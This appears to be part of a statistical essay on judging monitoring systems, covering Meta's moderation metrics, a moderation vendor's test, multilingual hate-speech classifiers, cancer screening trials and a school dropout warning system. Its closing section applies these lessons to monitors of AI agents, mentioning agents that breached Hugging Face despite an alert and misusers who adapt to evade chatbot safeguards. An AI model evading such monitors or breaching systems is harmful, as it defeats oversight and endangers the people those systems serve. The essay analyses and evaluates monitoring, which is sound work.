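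The evidence supports Meta's claim that it now deletes far fewer harmless posts, but its claim that users see hardly any more harm is less certain. The Nextdoor trials give some reason for doubt, because Meta now waits for user reports before acting on milder violations, and waiting for reports made Nextdoor's first filter so weak.

### Errors and appeals under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, with separate figures for each official EU language. They must also publish how many users complained about moderation decisions and how many decisions they reversed. Readers can easily mistake the share of appeals that succeed for the error rate.

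Suppose a platform deletes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 20% of the mistaken deletions and 5% of the correct ones, which makes 2,000 justified appeals and 4,500 unjustified ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 31% of the appealed deletions and 2% of all deletions, although 10% of all deletions were mistakes.

The share of decisions reversed also depends on who decides the appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people wrongly banned from Facebook or Instagram can often appeal only to another AI system. If that system makes the same mistakes as the first, it will uphold wrong decisions, and the low reversal rate will make the moderation look accurate.

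Meta instead estimates precision by having people label a sample of removed content (*Precision*, 2025), so the estimate does not depend on who chooses to appeal. It still rests on the company's own judgement. Even with 91% precision, Meta can make a very large number of mistakes. If users post 200 billion items in a quarter and Meta wrongly deletes 0.05% of them, which is within the limit it reports, it makes 100 million mistakes.

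Better reporting tools for users can make one published measure, Meta's proactive rate, look worse. In November 2026, Meta made it easier for people in the EU to flag illegal content, according to *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026). If users report more posts before Meta's software finds them, the proactive rate will fall even if harmful posts come down sooner.

### A detector with an AUC of 1.000

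Smaller platforms often buy their moderation from another company. In October 2026, *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) tested one such service, Tuteliq Detect, which screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. Language models wrote the 2,332 test messages, and many of the harmless ones closely resembled harmful ones.

The detector for gambling problems ranked every harmful English message above every harmless one, for an AUC of 1.000. It raised no false alarms, but it missed 14.4% of the harmful messages because the service recommended no action on them. Some threshold must have separated the two groups perfectly, but the service's rule for turning scores into actions didn't match it.

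The lack of false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks. The test included only 118 harmless English messages about gambling, so the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate reaches up to 3.2%. The interval for the detection rate reaches down to 78.1%. If 1% of real messages are harmful, these two limits give:

precision = (0.781 × 0.01) ÷ (0.781 × 0.01 + 0.032 × 0.99) ≈ 20%

The test results are therefore compatible with a detector whose flags are always correct and with one whose flags are wrong four times out of five. Tuzhykov would have needed about 480 harmless messages with no false alarms to raise the cautious limit on the share of correct flags to 50%, and about 4,400 to raise it to 90%.

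Real precision is probably well above 20%, because most messages on a real platform are much easier to recognise as harmless. But the detection rates may be too high. Across all six kinds of harm, the service caught 94% of the harmful test messages written by Claude but only 68% of the few written by another model, Qwen. It also caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but 64% of those in which a bystander reported harm to someone else. A company that Tuteliq had engaged paid for the study, though Tuteliq had no editorial control.

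### Languages that moderation serves badly

Tuteliq's service did at least as well in Ukrainian as in English, but other systems have much larger gaps between languages. In the Twitter simulation, the reported number of moderators could prevent a meaningful share of exposure to hate in English, French and German. Tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained almost unmoderated, partly because Twitter had too few moderators for the volume.

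More staff would help less where the software also ranks posts badly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and harmless statements that look hateful. These are the results for two versions of Qwen3Guard, one of the classifiers that Karne tested:

| Language | AUC, small model | AUC, large model | Hate missed, large model | Harmless text flagged, large model |
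|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 9% | 26% |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 63% | 29% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 77% | 20% |

The larger model was much better in English and most other languages, but it was close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script. Native speakers judged the same cases far more accurately, so the cases weren't impossible to judge. Qwen3Guard was built to screen requests to chatbots, which may explain some of its errors, but not why it did so much worse in these two languages. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which has a commercial interest in showing that other systems fall short, but they used public test sets.

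Hindi had the lowest false alarm rate of all eleven languages. A company that published only its mistaken removals would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group, even though the system missed most of the hate aimed at them.

A single worldwide prevalence figure can hide the same problem. Suppose 90% of views are in languages where hate speech prevalence is 0.03%, and 10% are in languages where it is 0.23%. The platform can correctly report 0.05% overall. If every user has 1,000 views a week, about 26% of users in the first group and 90% in the second would see hate speech each week.

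## Cancer screening: earlier detection and deaths

Cancer screening programmes test people without symptoms to find tumours while treatment can still cure them. A programme can easily count the cancers it finds, just as a platform can count the posts it removes, but that count doesn't show how many people lived longer. Researchers therefore randomly assign large groups of people to screening or no screening and compare how many in each group die. In some of these trials, screening found more cancers, and found them earlier, without a measurable fall in deaths.

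### Why survival after diagnosis misleads

Suppose a woman has a tumour that will cause symptoms at 67 and kill her at 70, whatever her doctors do. She lives for three years after diagnosis if the tumour is found when symptoms appear, and seven if screening finds it at 63. In a group of patients like her, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without anyone living longer. Lead time bias is this increase in measured survival when earlier diagnosis does not delay death.

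Length bias arises because slow-growing cancers are detectable for longer before they cause symptoms, so screening is more likely to find them. Suppose 100 fast cancers and 100 slow ones become detectable each year, and that the fast ones cause symptoms after six months and the slow ones after four years. On any given day, 50 fast cancers and 400 slow ones are detectable but not yet causing symptoms. If a perfect test found all of them that day, 89% would be slow, although only half of all cancers are slow. Patients whose cancer was found by screening would then live longer on average than other patients, even if early treatment did nothing.

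Overdiagnosis means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, for instance because the patient would have died of something else first. If 100 people in a town get cancer and 40 die of it, survival is 60%. If screening also finds 50 harmless cancers, survival rises to 73%, but the same 40 people die and another 50 go through treatment they don't need.

A randomised trial avoids all three problems by counting deaths among everyone in each group from the day of assignment, so the date of diagnosis doesn't matter. People who skip their screening stay in the screening group, which is important because people who volunteer for screening often differ from those who don't. In the ovarian cancer trial described below, 77% of unscreened volunteers who developed the disease survived for a year, compared with 68% of patients nationally. Comparing screened volunteers with the general public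 would have made that difference look like a benefit of screening.

Such a trial also tests the whole programme at once. Attendance, the test itself, follow-up scans and surgery all affect the number of deaths, so researchers don't have to estimate the effect of each step separately.

### Ovarian cancer: earlier stages, similar deaths

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) recruited 202,638 women aged 50 to 74 between 2001 and 2005. A quarter had an annual blood test for CA125, a protein that often rises in ovarian cancer. Software checked for a rise in each woman's level over time, and women at elevated risk had a repeat test and an ultrasound scan. Another quarter had only an annual ultrasound scan, and half had no screening. Screening ended in 2011, and *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues,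 2021) reported deaths up to June 2020.

The blood-test programme detected cancer well. It found 212 cancers and missed 41 that came to light within a year of a test, for a detection rate of 84%. It also shifted diagnoses to earlier stages, which run from I (confined to the ovaries or tubes) to IV (spread to distant organs):

| Per 100,000 women | Blood-test group | No screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian and tubal cancers | 1,031 | 1,003 |
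| Stage I or II | 389 | 281 |
| Stage III or IV | 632 | 709 |
| Deaths from these cancers | 585 | 611 |

Stage I cancers were 47% more common than without screening, and stage IV cancers were 25% less common. But the risk of dying was only 4% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% lower to 10% higher. The ultrasound group had no clear shift in stage and no significant fall in deaths.

Overdiagnosis can't explain much of this, because the groups had nearly the same number of cancers. Menon and colleagues think that the cancers found earlier were probably too aggressive for the treatments of the time to cure, even at an early stage. In support, they report that 14.8% of women with stage I cancer died of it in the blood-test group, compared with 9.4% in the unscreened group. These were only 23 and 20 deaths, so chance may account for some of the difference.

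The shift in stage was also too small to save many lives. Half of the cancers in the unscreened group were stage III, which killed about three quarters of the women who had it, and screening barely reduced the number of stage III cancers. If women in the blood-test group had died at the same rate as unscreened women with the same stage of cancer, screening would have reduced deaths by only about 7%. Even a trial of this size can't reliably detect an effect that small.

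Some of the benefit of earlier detection may have been lost after detection. Menon and colleagues say, in retrospect, that follow-up tests could have been faster and that doctors could have acted sooner when CA125 rose but a scan looked normal. Many early tumours of the most aggressive kind are probably too small to show reliably on a scan. Treatment has improved since 2011, so a similar programme might do better today, but establishing that would take another long trial. An earlier analysis, after about 11 years, had suggested 11% fewer deaths. The researchers kept following the women because the difference between the groups seemed to be growing, but the apparent benefit shrank.

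### NHS-Galleri: a blood test for many cancers

GRAIL's Galleri blood test checks fragments of DNA for chemical patterns typical of tumours and predicts which organ the DNA came from. In the NHS-Galleri trial, 142,250 people in England, aged 50 to 77 when invited, gave blood up to three times, a year apart. The laboratory tested the samples from a random half of participants and stored the rest. Participants heard back only if a test was positive, so most didn't know which group they were in.

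*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports a specificity of 99.55%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that a test correctly clears, so the false alarm rate was 0.45% per test, or about 1.2 false alarms per 100 people over the three rounds. Of the 1,801 positive results, 937 (52%) led to a cancer diagnosis, a much higher precision than that of most monitors in earlier sections. The test was weaker at detection, catching 31% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year, ranging from 89% of liver and bile duct cancers to 2.5% of melanomas.

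GRAIL funded the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis with an academic trials unit. The main goal was to reduce stage III and IV diagnoses of 12 cancers that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The designers had expected a fall of about 20%. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, found none:

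| People with one of the 12 cancers | Tested | Not tested | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03–1.30) |
| Stage III or IV | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) |
| Stage IV only | 342 | 397 | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |

A rise in stage III cancers, from 287 to 360, offset the drop in stage IV cancers. Some of the extra stage III cancers might otherwise have reached stage IV before anyone noticed them, so finding them earlier could help those patients. Others may be cancers that people in the untested group also have but don't yet know about. Sasieni and colleagues can't yet separate early diagnosis from overdiagnosis. They acknowledge that the extra cancers may be slower-growing, but consider overdiagnosis unlikely because in earlier studies people with positive results survived about as long as the average patient, even when their cancer was at an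 early stage. If they are right, the number of cancers diagnosed in the untested group should catch up over the next few years.

NHS-Galleri's public statement presents the results more favourably, emphasising that the tested group had at least 20% fewer stage IV diagnoses in the second and third rounds. That figure excludes the first round, when the reduction was 9% for the 12 cancers. Later rounds may better represent an established programme, as Sasieni and colleagues argue, but their results also look better partly because a cancer found in the first round can't be diagnosed again in the second. Across all three rounds, the reduction was 14%, with a confidence interval that just reaches no effect.

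The statement also says that adding Galleri to the usual NHS screening detected four times more cancers than that screening alone. This is roughly correct for cancers found by screening, which numbered 1,173 in the tested group and 290 in the other. But the total number of people diagnosed with cancer was only 7% higher in the tested group, at 3,637 compared with 3,400. So roughly 700 of the 937 people whose cancer Galleri found would probably have been diagnosed by the end of follow-up anyway. The test can help them only if starting treatment earlier makes a difference.

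It is disputed whether fewer late-stage cancers would mean fewer deaths. Researchers chose late-stage diagnoses as the main measure because they can count them years before they can compare deaths. In The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, a researcher who studied trials for five types of cancer says it is difficult to use late-stage diagnoses to predict deaths, especially for a test that combines many cancers. GRAIL stands by its choice and objects that the pooled analysis covers tests for single cancers.

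In UKCTOCS, a 25% fall in stage IV ovarian cancer had no clear effect on deaths, which is good reason for caution. But Menon and colleagues note that much of the benefit of lung and bowel screening is linked to fewer stage IV cancers, and NHS-Galleri covers both cancers. The NHS-Galleri researchers plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final blood test, but the trial isn't large enough to detect a modest reduction reliably.

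The editorial published with the main results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test is ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*). That seems right for now, although the trial doesn't rule out a later benefit.

Positive tests can also affect patients outside the trial, because following them up requires the same scans and specialists those patients need. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a 2026 study of waiting times for cancer diagnosis in England found modest delays associated with the trial. The researchers attribute these delays to the extra diagnostic work.

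### MASAI: fewer readings and fewer interval cancers

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could help radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). Software scored each image from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

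*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come from recalling more healthy women. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The position paper takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, but the evidence is weak because overdiagnosis would also produce small cancers that haven't spread.

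The final results, published in January 2026, add a better measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counts interval cancers, breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women across both groups.

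That is 12% fewer, or about 82 women instead of 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, but both figures are based on even fewer cases.

The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is a closer measure of patient benefit than the number of cancers found by screening. Finding harmless tumours raises the detection count but doesn't reduce interval cancers, since a harmless tumour would rarely have come to light between screenings. Interval cancers are also more likely to be fatal than those found at screening (Femtech Insider, *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*).

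In MASAI, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. So only about one in seven of the extra cancers would have appeared within the next two years. The others might have been found at a later screening, caused symptoms years afterwards or never caused any harm.

Even a definite fall in interval cancers wouldn't show that fewer women die, because some women diagnosed earlier might still die at the same age, like the woman in the lead time example. MASAI's results can still be useful without evidence of fewer deaths, because Sweden already screens for breast cancer, and a method that performs at least as well with 44% less reading frees radiologists for other patients.

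### Accurate warnings about school dropout

Wisconsin's public schools had a similar problem with the Dropout Early Warning System, which the state used from 2012 to 2023 to estimate each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

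The state hadn't randomised the warnings, so Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students had almost the same scores, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off would probably come from the label. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the rate by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12.

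The data are therefore compatible with no benefit or a large one, since 5 points is roughly the gap between a school in the 35th percentile for graduation and one in the 85th. The method also measures only the label's effect near the cut-off. If counsellors helped students on both sides equally, the label would make no difference even if the help worked. But two earlier randomised trials of similar systems, in 73 and 41 schools, also found little benefit. In the larger trial, the system slightly reduced chronic absence in the first year and had no effect on the other outcomes measured.

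Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools lacked the guidance and resources to follow a warning with effective help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the state never systematically recorded how schools responded, so nobody can check which kinds of help worked.

Perdomo and colleagues' other explanation is that dropout in Wisconsin depends heavily on a student's school and district. Five schools account for 10% of all dropouts in the state. Adding test scores, absences and other personal details to a model that already used school and district information improved it only slightly. They argue that directing help to struggling schools would work at least as well as picking out individual students, and would cost less. This conclusion may not hold in places where students at the same school differ more in their risk.

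The Wisconsin system also shows why accuracy in live use can be misleading. If a school helped every high-risk student to graduate, the warnings would look like false alarms and the AUC would fall, whereas it would hold steady if the warnings changed nothing.

### Where the comparison with AI monitoring holds

The same problem affects a monitor for AI agents. If staff stop every dangerous run in time, the records may contain no harm to confirm that the flags were right. Lead time also has a close parallel. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert two weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face, but the alert didn't prevent the breach. Length bias applies to any company that checks its systems only at intervals, because a check is more likely to coincide with a problem that lasts weeks than with one that lasts minutes. When OpenAI refers someone to the police who would never have hurt anyone,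 the referral resembles overdiagnosis, although a doctor can at least confirm that a tumour exists.

Tumours don't adapt to a screening test, so a trial can stay informative for years, until treatments or the test itself change. But people trying to misuse a chatbot learn which requests get through and move to other accounts or companies, so a safeguard that prevented harm during a trial may prevent much less a few months later.

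Trials of AI monitoring are feasible for some harms and not for others. Nextdoor randomised its users to test whether hiding offensive posts reduced what people saw, and hospitals have randomised wards to test sepsis alerts. Rare harms are much harder to study this way, because a trial needs about 475 cases of harm in its unmonitored group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. NHS-Galleri had 688 late-stage cancers among about 71,000 untested people. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000 each year, a one-year trial would need almost 50 million users in each group. The largest chatbot companies have that many users, but they would also have to find out what happened to those users after they logged off.
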